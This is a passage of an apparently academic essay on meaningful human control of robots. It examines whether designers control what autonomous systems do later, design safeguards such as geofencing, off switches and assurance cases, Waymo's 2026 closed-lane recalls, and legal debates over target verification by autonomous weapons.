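4. A robot can meet the tracking condition, and its actions can trace back to a designer's understanding, when the designer is no longer there.
5. Therefore, a designer can be in control of what a robot later does.

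The conclusion follows from the premises, but premise 3 goes slightly further than the paper does by treating tracking and tracing as jointly sufficient for control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call them necessary conditions, although they sometimes write as if the two together were enough. Someone who accepts them as necessary but not sufficient can conclude only that being a designer or being absent does not rule out being in control.

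The argument also relies on tracing to pick out the designer. Veluwenkamp shows why by distinguishing motivating reasons, which move somebody to act, from normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that robots should track normative reasons, because a person with an irresistible addiction acts on motivating reasons but is not in control.

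But many normative reasons belong to everybody. If the risk of an accident is a reason for the driver to want the car to slow down, it is also a reason for the designer. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are shared in this way. A car that responds to such a reason tracks both people's reasons equally, so we can't tell from its behaviour which of them is in control. Veluwenkamp prefers to settle that by the tracing condition alone, which seems sensible. Designers then can't claim control just because their robot behaves well; at least one of them must also understand the robot and accept responsibility for it.

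### Can a machine be part of a person's mechanism?

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Fischer and Ravizza were writing about a single person, and even the drunk driver is the same man when he drinks and when he drives. Premise 2 extends their theory to a mechanism that may run years later, used by strangers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven support this premise only briefly, by appealing to the extended mind, and a reader may well doubt that a missile is part of anybody's mind.

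A person can control what a machine later does without her mind extending into it. Suppose a tenant tells her bank's computer to pay the rent on the first of every month unless this would take her account below a certain sum. On the first of March, the computer makes the payment while she is asleep. She has paid her rent, and it would be strange to say that she merely influenced its payment. If her balance had been too low, the computer would have withheld the money, for the same reason she had in mind when she chose the limit.

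Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, argues that only persons, not autonomous systems, can properly satisfy Fischer and Ravizza's conditions. On her view, a responsible agent must be able to give other people reasons, respond to their demands and accept blame, and no machine can do any of this, however independently it operates.

She is probably right about machines, but premise 2 doesn't require the machine to meet the conditions by itself, and a person can meet the ownership condition. The responsiveness condition is more difficult, because Fischer and Ravizza's mechanism has to lead someone to *recognise* reasons, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only behaviour that varies with them. A thermometer's reading varies with the temperature, but the thermometer doesn't recognise anything. The best reply is that the designers recognised the reasons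 earlier, when they worked out that the presence of children at a target is a reason to hold fire and made the robot behave accordingly.

That reply works only for reasons the designers thought of. If the tenant's landlord sells the building in February, she has a good reason not to pay him in March, but the computer will pay him anyway. A robot trained on examples may respond correctly to cases nobody considered. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask designers to demonstrate beforehand that it will, and they would have trouble doing so.

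### Wood's thermostat

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, objects that the tracking condition is too demanding. He sets his office thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, and it heats or cools the room as necessary. One day, a colleague who may fall ill if the room is too cold is coming to a meeting. That is a moral reason to raise the temperature, which the thermostat cannot detect. Yet the thermostat is surely under Wood's control.

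Wood also imagines a smarter thermostat, in case a simple one doesn't count as autonomous. It senses how warm he feels, learns to predict this, and adjusts the room to suit him. He can change the setting only early in the morning. On the day of the visit he is wearing a thick sweater, so the thermostat lowers the temperature, which is bad for his colleague. Wood says that the thermostat is still under meaningful human control, and that the problem is that he forgot about his colleague. Similarly, he says, international law doesn't require weapons to track reasons, because nobody expects a weapon to make decisions.

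The best response to Wood's thermostat example is that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the tracking condition to the people and the equipment together. Wood and his thermostat together respond to reasons quite well, since he would have turned the heating up if he had remembered the visit. He forgot, but Fischer and Ravizza require only that people have a mechanism that can act on good reasons, not that they act on every one. On this reading, the thermostat isn't a counterexample. Wood has some reason to read the condition more strictly, though, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven complain that autonomous weapons "cannot track the reasoning required by international law".

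This response helps the owner much more than the designer. Wood and his thermostat respond to the colleague's illness only because Wood comes in each morning and can take account of the day's visitors, which the engineers who designed the thermostat can't do. If the colleague telephones at noon and nobody can change the setting after dawn, nobody can make the thermostat respond to the new reason. The person who set it is still the author of the setting, but can't protect the colleague. If a robot will work unsupervised for a long time, its designers have to build in the responsiveness it will need, or somebody has to keep it away from situations that call for more.

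Wood accepts that people can control a machine they aren't watching. He thinks a system is under control if it extends its user's will, which requires the user to understand it well enough to foresee what it will do. He argues that limits set before an attack can achieve such control. He disagrees with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven about what this control consists of. He attributes it mainly to the people who deploy a weapon and says much less about those who design it.

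### Firing into the air

Wood's other example is a person who fires a gun blindly into the air. The shooter doesn't control where the bullets land but, Wood says, clearly has meaningful control over the gun and is using it negligently and criminally. If uncertainty about where a bullet lands meant a loss of control, a gust of wind would also take control away, and people could have meaningful control over their weapons only in good weather.

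Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for sufficient reliability. A marksman whose shots drift a few centimetres in a breeze may still have it, but someone shooting blindly into the air above a town does not.

The gun itself is a better objection, because it seems wrong to let the shooter say "I wasn't in control". But a drunk driver can't use that excuse either, even though he really wasn't in control of the car. People are often to blame precisely because they gave up control they should have kept, so the shooter's guilt doesn't show that he had the control that matters here. He could make the gun fire, but those who demand meaningful human control over weapons are worried about where the bullets go.

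Wood accepts the distinction between controlling a tool and controlling outcomes, and rightly points out that almost every action carries some risk of an outcome the person can't control. It would be unreasonable to demand complete control of outcomes from anyone. But if control of the tool were sufficient, a company that released a robot with no idea what it would do could claim meaningful control over it because the company had decided when to release it, and that can't be what people are asking for. Much like the shooter, designers who release an unpredictable robot are answerable for what happens but don't control it.

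### Is design only influence?

A more general worry is that designers may only influence what a robot later does, as parents influence their children, without controlling it. Parents greatly affect what their children do later in life, but we don't say that they control the decisions their children make at forty.

Unlike a robot, the forty-year-old has long since taken responsibility for her own way of making decisions, and she can reject what her parents taught her. Battaglia's argument that machines can't own their decisions supports the case for the designer's control here, because if it is right, no responsible agent stands between the designer and the robot's act. The designer may be less like a parent than like the manipulator in philosophers' stories who implants a way of making decisions in someone else's head. Critics of Fischer and Ravizza use such stories to argue that a person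 can respond to reasons and still not be responsible. Whether or not they are right about people, the manipulator is the natural person to hold responsible in these stories.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a person can control an event without being close to it in space or time, and without being its immediate cause. Control differs from influence in how reliably the result follows the person's reasons, not in how close the person is. Engineers who put a bend in a road influence how fast people drive, but some drivers will still speed round it. An engineer who fits a limiter that no driver can switch off sets the car's top speed. If she had chosen a lower one for a good reason, every car with the limiter would have had a lower top speed.

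The limiter also shows how narrow a designer's control may be. The engineer controls the top speed but not where the car goes. Similarly, the programmer who wrote the bank's software may have ensured that no instruction is ever paid twice. If so, he controls that feature of the tenant's payment, but he didn't pay her rent and has never heard of her. It therefore makes more sense to ask which features of a robot's behaviour its designers control than whether they control the robot. The designers of a Harpy, for instance, can control what kind of signal it will attack but not which particular radar it hits.

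A sceptic can still object that control requires the ability to change what the robot does, which designers usually lack once it is in use. Fischer and Ravizza would answer that this ability is regulative control, which Zappa didn't need to be responsible for playing the banjo. That is a good answer when deciding who to blame, but it is less satisfying when the aim is to prevent harm, because the people at risk from a weapon would want someone to be able to stop it.

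How much the designers' inability to intervene matters depends on how well the robot tracks the relevant reasons. If it would reliably hold fire when children are present, the children are safe even though no one can intervene. The inability matters when something comes up that the designers didn't allow for. In those cases they don't have guidance control either, because the robot isn't responding to the reason that matters. Designers can fairly claim to control the features they fixed in situations for which they have made the robot responsive, and can show that they have. In other situations they have only influence, as the sceptic claims.

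### Control for bad ends

On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a system can be under meaningful human control and still behave badly. Suppose a commander knows that an autonomous weapon can't comply with the laws of war but uses it in an unlawful attack anyway, because it gives her an advantage. They say that the weapon meets both conditions, so it is under her control throughout this deliberate crime. It responds to her reasons, bad as they are, and to the features of the battlefield that she wants it to respond to, and its actions trace back to someone who understood what she was doing.

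This is hard to reconcile with Veluwenkamp's view that a system must track normative reasons, since there were strong normative reasons not to attack and the weapon responded to none of them. On his reading, the weapon would fail the tracking condition even though it did what the commander wanted. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's verdict seems closer to what people ordinarily mean by control, but the word "moral" then adds less to their definition than one might have hoped. Similarly, designers who skilfully build a robot to hunt down members of an ethnic minority may have more control over what it does than kinder designers have over a rescue robot that often behaves in ways they didn't expect.

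## How do designers build human control into a robot?

Designers can claim control over a feature of a robot's behaviour only if they have made sure it holds when they aren't there. Some design measures restrict what the robot can do, and others help an operator notice when it is going wrong. All of these measures depend on assumptions about the robot and the place where it works, and tend to fail when those assumptions are false.

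### Physical limits

The simplest measure is to build a robot that can't do much harm. A small battery limits how far it can go, and a weak motor limits how hard it can push. Suppose a hospital buys a 100-kilogram robot to carry medicines along its corridors. The energy of a moving body is half its mass times the square of its speed, so the robot carries about 140 joules at 6 kilometres per hour and about 560 at 12. If its motor can't drive it faster than 6 kilometres per hour, no software fault can make it hit someone with 560 joules.

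Limiting a robot's speed through its motor has the advantage of working even if the robot recognises nothing around it. But the designers have assumed a level floor, and on a ramp the robot may roll faster than its motor can drive it. They have also assumed that the danger comes from speed, although a slow robot can still block a fire exit. The limit also applies when speed would be useful, so the robot can't deliver an urgent drug faster.

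Designers can also limit a robot physically by leaving out a sensor. A delivery robot without a camera can't film patients, but it may also be unable to tell a patient lying on the floor from a bag of laundry. A robot can't satisfy the tracking condition for facts it can't detect.

### The operational design domain

An operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as place, weather, speed and traffic, for which designers have built a system. A carmaker might restrict automated driving to motorways in dry weather. If the restriction appears only in the manual, the driver can ignore it. To enforce it, the designers have to make the car detect that it is about to leave the domain and program a safe response.

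*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) mentions two techniques for keeping a machine within set boundaries. Geofencing compares a vehicle's position with a boundary on a map and keeps the vehicle inside it. Envelope protection, which comes from aviation, stops a pilot's commands from taking the aircraft outside its operational limits.

Geofencing works well because a vehicle can determine its position by satellite. Other conditions are harder to detect. A car may have to recognise fog using the same cameras that the fog obscures. If its software doesn't recognise a row of traffic cones, the car won't detect that it has left its domain and will carry on. Envelope protection can also intervene when it shouldn't. If a sensor wrongly indicates that the aircraft is near its limit, the computer may block a correct command.

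### Off switches and minimum risk states

Designers can make a robot shut itself down when nobody could react in time. In his essay for the University of York, McDermid recommends an automatic off switch only where shutting down is acceptable. The switch must detect undesirable behaviour reliably and act fast enough to prevent harm.

Many factories put a robot arm behind a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the arm when somebody breaks one. Suppose the arm takes half a second to stop and people walk towards it at up to 1.6 metres per second. They can cover up to 0.8 metres in that time, so the curtain has to be at least that far from anywhere the arm can reach. The arm may still hit somebody who runs, or somebody who walks if its brakes have worn and it now takes a full second to stop.

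A light curtain only has to detect that something has crossed a line. Building a switch that detects dangerous behaviour in general is much harder, especially for a robot that adapts as it works. If the switch uses the same camera and software as the robot's ordinary decisions, an error that sends the robot towards a child may also prevent the switch from working. Designers therefore have good reason to give the switch its own sensor. They also need to limit false alarms, because staff who must restart a robot ten times a shift will be tempted to disable the switch.

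Many robots can't safely stop wherever they are. A car that cuts its motor in the fast lane endangers everyone behind it, and a drone that cuts its motors in flight falls. Designers therefore choose a minimum risk state for these robots, and the robot has to keep working until it reaches that state. McDermid's example for cars is a stop at the side of the road, which may take a few tens of seconds. A ship may need several days to reach port, or it may be better off staying where it is until a rescue crew arrives.

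But a robot is most likely to need this state when part of it has broken. A car whose front camera has failed may have to cross two lanes without it. Designers can add spare sensors and brakes, but they have to show that the car will keep driving safely despite each possible fault, including faults in its AI. McDermid considers this the hardest of the measures to justify. The designers may also have chosen the wrong state for the situation. After a collision, for instance, a car that pulls over may drag somebody trapped underneath it.

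### Changing the surroundings

People can simplify the part of the world a robot works in instead of building a robot that can cope with more of it. A driverless train on a fenced track, with doors along the platform edge, rarely meets a pedestrian, so its designers hardly need to predict what pedestrians will do. A separate lane for driverless buses and a hospital lift used only by delivery robots work in much the same way. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues likewise treat the physical surroundings as something to design along with the machine.

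Separation fails when people or vehicles enter the space reserved for robots. Road works may push ordinary traffic into the bus lane, and a nurse in a hurry may take the robots' lift. A self-driving bus built for an empty lane may have no good response to a cyclist, so leaving out the sensors that detect cyclists just because none are supposed to be there would be a mistake.

Designers also rarely own the robot's surroundings. A city has to build the lane and keep it clear, which takes space from the people who used it before. The safety of the bus then depends partly on a road-mending crew its designers have never met, so this looks more like control shared with the city than control by design.

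### Telling the operator when to doubt the machine

If a robot has an operator, designers can also try to help the operator catch the robot's mistakes. Operators often can't catch mistakes when they can see only the machine's output, so designers need to show them more than that.

A surgical robot that helps remove gallbladders might label the structures on the surgeon's screen, then propose to clip and cut the cystic duct, a short tube joining the gallbladder to the main bile duct. Cutting the main duct by mistake would seriously injure the patient. The designers could display the robot's uncertainty by putting "97%" beside the duct's label. This is useful if about 97 in 100 labels with that figure are right, but the figure may be far too high for a patient whose anatomy is unlike anything in the training data. Even an accurate figure doesn't help the surgeon work out whether this label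 is one of the three in 100 that are wrong.

A defeater is information that reduces someone's justification for believing a claim. Philosophers distinguish undercutting defeaters, which show that the evidence for the claim is unreliable in this case, from rebutting defeaters, which are independent evidence that the claim is false.

For the surgical robot, an undercutting defeater might be a warning that the image differs greatly from the training images, perhaps because the tissue is badly inflamed. Another would be a map of the image showing that the label depended mostly on the position of a metal instrument, as the husky classifier depended on snow. A rebutting defeater might come from a dye that makes bile glow under infrared light. If a second camera shows bile flowing from the liver through the labelled tube towards the intestine, the tube is probably the main duct.

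The dye would give the surgeon a reason to think the tube is the main duct even if the robot had never labelled anything. The warning about the picture only gives the surgeon a reason to trust the label less. Inflamed tissue isn't evidence that the tube is the main duct, so the surgeon still needs another way to identify it.

Both kinds of warning can be wrong. Suppose the robot mislabels the duct in 10 operations out of 1,000. The picture warning appears in 9 of those 10, but also in 99 of the 990 operations where the label is right. Surgeons who stop the robot and check the dye at each of these 108 warnings will catch nine errors, which seems well worth the trouble. But if they notice that eleven out of twelve warnings are false, they may start to ignore them.

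Designers can find useful defeaters by listing the ways the robot could be wrong and asking what information would reveal each one. Engineers already do this for mechanical parts, and call it failure mode and effects analysis. The method doesn't help with failures nobody thought of. It is also easy to miss a fault that affects both the main system and the check, such as blood covering a lens that both cameras share.

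Operators also need the information in time to use it. When the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, its crew had a schedule of civilian flights, and one screen showed the aircraft climbing, whereas an attacker would have been descending. But the crew member who checked the schedule got confused by the time zones, and the screen that showed the climb was far from the one showing the flight path. The designers of the surgical robot should therefore put the warning beside the label and make the robot wait while the surgeon looks.

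### Four properties to design for

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues try to make the tracking and tracing conditions usable for engineers. They propose four properties and illustrate them partly with a car that normally drives itself but needs its driver to supervise and take over on request.

They want the system to have an explicit *moral* operational design domain, which covers what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. People can use a hammer as a weapon, for example, but they ought not to. For the car, the relevant moral reasons include avoiding crashes, saving time and giving older people more independence, and these may conflict. Designers would describe the places where the car will drive, interview the people affected about what matters there, and use the answers to set limits on the car. The car might be able to drive past a school at 50 kilometres per hour, but parents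 might persuade the designers that it shouldn't when children are going home.

A geofence and a clock could enforce a limit on where and when a robot operates. A rule such as "Don't intimidate pedestrians" would be much harder to enforce, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that the boundaries of the moral domain will stay blurred. They want people, not the machine, to decide when to depart from that domain and whether using the machine is acceptable at all.

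The people and the machine also need compatible representations of the task, the surroundings and each other's abilities. For example, if the driver believes the car is steering but the software has left steering to the driver, nobody is steering. Designers have to decide what each side needs to represent. The car may need only a pedestrian's position and path, or also an estimate of their age, since a small child is more likely to run into the road. They then check whether the software's assumptions about people are true and whether drivers can predict what the car will do.

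Another property concerns the people who will carry the responsibility, who need both the ability and the authority to control the system. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from earlier work a rule that amounts to:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

If the car warns of a danger only at the last second, the driver has full authority to brake but hardly any ability to do so in time. A designer who leaves the driver responsible for the resulting crash has broken the rule. The designer could make the car warn earlier, have the driver share the steering throughout, or make the car switch to a fallback state when the driver stops paying attention. If none of these works, the driver shouldn't be held responsible.

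The remaining property is an explicit link between the machine's actions and the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Whoever sets the car's speed outside the school should realise at the time that this is a moral decision. After an accident, investigators should be able to find out who set it and why. Designers would record their decisions and reasons, as well as the car's sensor readings. If dozens of people and components contributed to the accident, investigators may be unable to tell whose decision was decisive, even with a complete record.

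Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues arrived at the four properties by structured brainstorming, and they haven't tested whether systems with these properties cause less harm. They consider all four necessary for meaningful human control, but not sufficient even together. They also say that each is a matter of degree, and that a system falls outside meaningful human control if it completely lacks one of them. Few real systems do, so the list rules out very little. It is more useful as a set of questions for a design meeting, especially whether the person who will be blamed could have done anything to prevent the harm.

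### Confidence before use

Designers who have built these measures still need good reason to believe they work. McDermid calls this assurance, or "justified confidence". The most direct way to get it is to test the robot, but showing that a failure is rare takes a lot of testing.

Suppose a failure has probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers who want to be 95% confident that the true rate is below p need enough trials to bring this down to 5%:

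(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

To show that a car enters a closed lane less than once in a million miles, designers need about three million test miles with no entries, or about 4.7 million with one. The calculation assumes that the test miles resemble the miles customers will drive, so three million miles in sunny suburbs are poor evidence of how the car will behave near road works at night.

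Simulation can supply more test miles cheaply, but only in situations that somebody has modelled. If a robot follows a small set of explicit rules, engineers can sometimes test every case. *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, from the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes missions for naval robots in which each step can end only in success, failure or an exception, so that software can run through every variation and look for endless loops. This is a good way to find mistakes in the orders, but it can't establish whether the robot will distinguish a lifeboat from a wave on camera.

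Makers of complex systems commonly put the results together in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. For the hospital's delivery robot, the main claim might be that it won't injure anyone in the corridors. Supporting claims could be that it detects people three metres away, that it stops within one metre, and that its brakes come on if the power fails. The makers should also state the argument's assumptions, such as dry and level floors.

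Someone, often a regulator, then has to accept or reject the case. McDermid notes that regulators need the knowledge and skills to do this. A good reviewer checks the evidence and also looks for missing claims, such as the claim that the robot detects people who have fallen over.

McDermid asks for different evidence depending on who or what is supposed to prevent the harm. If the designers rely on an operator, they must show that the operator can and will step in. For an automatic off switch, they must show that it detects the boundary of acceptable behaviour in every scenario of use, and that shutting down is safe and secure. For a minimum risk state, they need evidence about everything the robot must still do to reach it.

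All this evidence applies to the robot as it was tested, in the conditions where it was tested. If the robot continues to learn after its release, it may stop behaving like the one the engineers tested. Designers can prevent that by freezing what it has learned until they have tested it again. But the world may still change, and training data that represented the roads well one year may not do so the next. Software that detects unfamiliar inputs can help, but only if someone has decided what the robot should do about them.

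Updates cause a similar problem, since a change that corrects one fault may introduce another. Strictly speaking, engineers have to repeat the three million miles after each change. In practice, they rerun their old tests and argue that the change affects only a small part of the robot's behaviour. That argument is more convincing for a list of separate rules than for a neural network, because a little retraining can change how the network responds to situations that seem unrelated to the fault.

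### Waymo's closed lanes

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis. On 18 May 2026, some of them drove into active construction zones on Californian freeways. Restrictions and corrective measures followed, including a June recall of nearly 4,000 cars, but the problem came back. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November.

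KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame that week. Another appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways in all its other markets too, although the order covered only California, as Potter points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

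Waymo filed two recalls the following week, and according to Rivers each appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The company had no permanent remedy yet for the problem with closed lanes, so it is keeping the cars off freeways in the interim. In effect, its designers had included freeways in the operational design domain on the assumption that the cars would recognise a closure, and they removed freeways when that assumption failed again. This restriction is sensible because a car can check whether it is on a freeway much more reliably than it can interpret a row of cones. It also shows an advantage of control by design, since one decision changed every car in the fleet. But the change came only after workers had been exposed to the danger repeatedly, and in California a regulator had to force it.

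The other recall concerns people who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions but its view of the officer was then temporarily blocked. The need to test what a car does when it loses sight of an officer halfway through is less obvious than the need to test whether it obeys one. Waymo completed an update for this on 6 November.

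Such updates may not work as intended. Late in 2025, Waymo changed its software to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. The federal road-safety regulator is investigating whether the change failed, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the change.

Yet Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024. It counted 64 crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have reported them to the police, or about 1.3 per million miles. That was 68% below the human rate in the same places, which works out to about 4 per million. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent.

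The advantage varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample there was small. The researchers judged from written descriptions which crashes were worth reporting, and they relied on mileage that Waymo supplied voluntarily. *Rise of the machines* also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, which fits the idea that a machine doesn't get drowsy or look at its phone.

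Waymo's more recent figures are similar. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's count of 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, gives the distance as 271 million miles and advises some caution about the method. These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers over the same distance.

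These results are strong evidence that Waymo's designers have a good deal of control over how its cars behave in ordinary traffic, but much weaker evidence about construction closures. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions in the closed freeway lanes, so those eleven incidents don't count toward its crash rate, however close the cars came to workers.

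## Can limits set in advance replace a human decision at the moment of action?

When Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes, the company could take the whole fleet off the freeways. People who launch a Harpy can't call it back, so the limits they set on where it searches and what it attacks have to be right at launch. Some writers think such limits can give people all the control they need, while others think a person must decide on each attack when it happens. The dispute is sharpest over weapons because a mistake there can kill people within seconds.

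### Why a person should decide each attack

One argument against replacing a human decision with preset limits rests on the wording of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take every practicable step to check that the target is military. According to Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Richard Moyes of Article 36 takes these words to refer to human beings. Moyes concludes that a human must apply legal judgment to each specific target at the time of the attack, and that programming a machine to do so instead is "an abrogation of human agency".

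The law also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Schwarz and the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey, writing in Asia Times in 2026, argue that this comparison remains a matter of judgment even when an army expresses it in numbers. They also point out that data from armed conflicts are hard to obtain and rarely cover the variety of situations in which a weapon will be used.

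The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that people have a moral duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has determined that the force is legitimate in that particular case. By this argument, even a machine that never made a mistake would be unacceptable, because nobody would have considered whether the person it killed should die.

Some of these reasons apply more widely than others. If the problem is a lack of information, better sensors or an emptier battlefield might solve it. Asaro's argument doesn't depend on how well the weapon performs, but it is about killing people, so it has much less force against a gun that shoots down missiles. A tank is an awkward case because the target is a machine with people inside.

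Human Rights Watch concluded in 2016 that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons could guarantee human control over individual attacks. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), it warned that civilians would be dangerously exposed if states failed to act.

### Control through rules

Those who disagree point out that people make most of the decisions behind an attack well before anyone fires. Mark Roorda argued in 2015 that NATO's procedures for choosing targets can keep an "autonomous" weapon under human control. As Sari describes them, staff gather intelligence about a possible target, check the quality of that intelligence, and consult legal advisers about whether they may attack. A commander then approves a prioritized list of targets. A separate list covers things that nobody may strike.

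Wood adopts Sean Welsh's distinction between a "policy loop", in which people define the rules a weapon will follow, and a "firing loop", in which the weapon carries out those rules. The people who launch a Harpy are outside its firing loop but inside its policy loop, and Wood argues that the policy loop is the one that matters for meaningful human control.

He describes several ways for people to use it. Physical limits are the hardest to get around. A drone with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away, and one that carries a single grenade can't bring down a tall building. Users can also choose a place and time when they expect few civilians, and program the weapon to switch itself off after an hour. They can set the confidence level required before it fires, require matching readings from several sensors, or load a list of markings that identify objects it must not attack.

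Suppose a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 and sends a weapon that can do this. Wood says that the weapon extends the soldier's will, and that every attack on an armoured vehicle there follows from what the soldier wanted. Because the soldier must be able to foresee roughly what the weapon will do, Wood excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. He also assumes that soldiers use the weapons in good faith.

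Wood compares such a weapon to a grenade. A soldier throws one into a building that enemies are firing from, without being sure that no civilians are inside. If a civilian dies, the soldier may or may not have been right to take the risk, but Wood thinks it would be strange to say that the soldier had no control over the grenade.

The comparison works better for uncertainty than for time. The soldier's information about the building is only seconds old when the grenade explodes, whereas a Harpy can search for two and a half hours. Wood accepts that people need to take more precautions as the delay grows, but denies that delay alone removes their control.

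Wood also thinks that a human in the loop may have less control than someone who launches a weapon and can't recall it. The person who plans the launch has to consider beforehand who might be nearby and what could go wrong. An analyst who approves whatever targets a piece of software recommends may not consider this, in effect leaving the decision to the software. The evidence on automation bias gives Wood some support. But an off-the-loop weapon doesn't prevent an officer from filling in the launch settings without much thought, especially after many launches.

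### The anti-tank weapon in two places

Wood's main example is an imaginary anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can reliably tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm machine. Whether anyone should use it depends on where it would operate.

Suppose a commander sends the weapon at night over a plain that the inhabitants have left, where there are 40 enemy tanks and one bulldozer that looks abandoned but is still in use. If the weapon is equally likely to come across any of these vehicles, the chance that its first target is civilian is 1 in 41, or about 2%. If another commander sends the same weapon over farmland at harvest time, where there are 10 tanks and 30 combine harvesters, the chance is 30 in 40, or 75%. The whole difference comes from the commander's choice of where to send it.

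Wood would probably accept the first use and reject the second. This is a good argument that the deployer matters, and it shows that a weapon with a serious defect may still have acceptable uses.

He also suggests that the commander could reduce the risk on farmland by attacking at night, when farmers are very unlikely to be out on their machines. But farmers often harvest through the night if they expect rain, and a family fleeing the fighting may take the tractor. How well a time limit protects people therefore depends on how well the commander knows local farming and what frightened people might do.

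Extra sensors help if each is fooled by different things. A bulldozer is large, loud and heavy, so it may satisfy the radar, the microphone and the vibration sensor. A camera might distinguish it from a tank, though not in fog or smoke. Wood notes that a tank on soft ground may produce hardly any vibration, and that users might sensibly switch that sensor off. The weapon would then find more tanks but have one fewer check.

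If the weapon does hit a bulldozer, Wood says it was still under meaningful human control, because the commander knew the risk and chose to take it. He may be right, but by this standard a weapon can be under control and still kill many farmers. Showing that people control a weapon doesn't show that they should use it, and Wood says his argument isn't necessarily a case for using such weapons.

### Who verifies the actual target?

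Sari, a professor of international law, argues that nobody can finish verifying a target before launching a weapon that will find the target on its own. The legal duty to verify applies to the particular person or object under attack. An officer may establish that rocket launchers are military objectives, but this does not establish whether the vehicle a sensor has just detected is a rocket launcher or a lorry.

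The courts have taken a similar view of places. Sari cites the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, in which the appeal judges refused to decide whether attacks were lawful from the character of the zones where they happened, and asked instead who or what the attackers had targeted in each incident. A commander's statement that a grid square was full of tanks would not be enough to establish what an attack there had targeted.

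Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining whether the law allows attacks on that kind of target, and confirming that the object about to be hit is that target. With a Harpy, people make the legal judgement before launch by deciding which radars count as hostile. The machine does much of the rest, but its share is fairly simple. It recognises a radar by the hostile signal that defines the category and breaks off the attack if the signal stops.

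Sari's other example is based on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognises targets from images. An operator normally assigns it a particular target. Sari imagines a version that searches an area for several kinds of military vehicle, ranks the ones it finds and tracks the one it selects until impact. This version would select targets by appearance, which is a less direct guide than a radar signal to whether something is a lawful target. Wood's anti-tank weapon has the same weakness, since "loud and heavy" is only a rough description of a tank.

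This also limits Roorda's argument. NATO's procedures end with positive identification of the target just before the attack, though headquarters may have given its approval weeks earlier. If a weapon finds its own targets, this last step happens after launch, when the people who carried out the earlier steps can no longer take part.

The same difficulty affects proportionality. A commander can't weigh the harm to civilians without knowing whether the tank will be in an empty field or beside a school. Sari thinks armies could have the weapon send its information back to a person, which takes time, or let the machine make the assessment, which current machines aren't good enough to do. They could also program the weapon to break off an attack whenever civilians or their property might be at risk. That would make the weapon much less useful to an army, but it is the most promising option for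 Wood, because people set that limit in advance.

Sari reads the treaty as requiring people to see that targets are verified properly, whether by a person or a machine, and he thinks a good enough machine could do all of the verification. If people can feasibly verify targets with more confidence than the machine, they generally have to, unless the delay would put them at too great a military disadvantage. He therefore disagrees with Moyes as well as with anyone who thinks the legal work is complete at launch.

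Wood could reply that he is writing about control, and that a weapon can be under control even if its use is illegal. That is consistent, but most people who ask for meaningful human control want it to protect civilians. If a commander can have such control when no person or machine has checked whether the target is a tank, it doesn't protect civilians very well.

### Stand-ins for moral principles

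Another objection would remain even if the weapon identified every tank correctly. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) argues that machines can't recognise moral properties, such as innocence, or act on a moral principle because it is moral. Programmers have to replace the principle with something a sensor can measure. His example is a rule to shoot only at weapon-carrying bipeds in light blue uniforms who aren't close to other bipeds. A machine could follow this rule perfectly and still shoot a man who was trying to surrender but hadn't yet put down his rifle.

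Miller doubts that anyone will find physical features that reliably match moral ones. A machine may learn to follow the physical features more accurately without coming any closer to understanding the moral features they stand in for.

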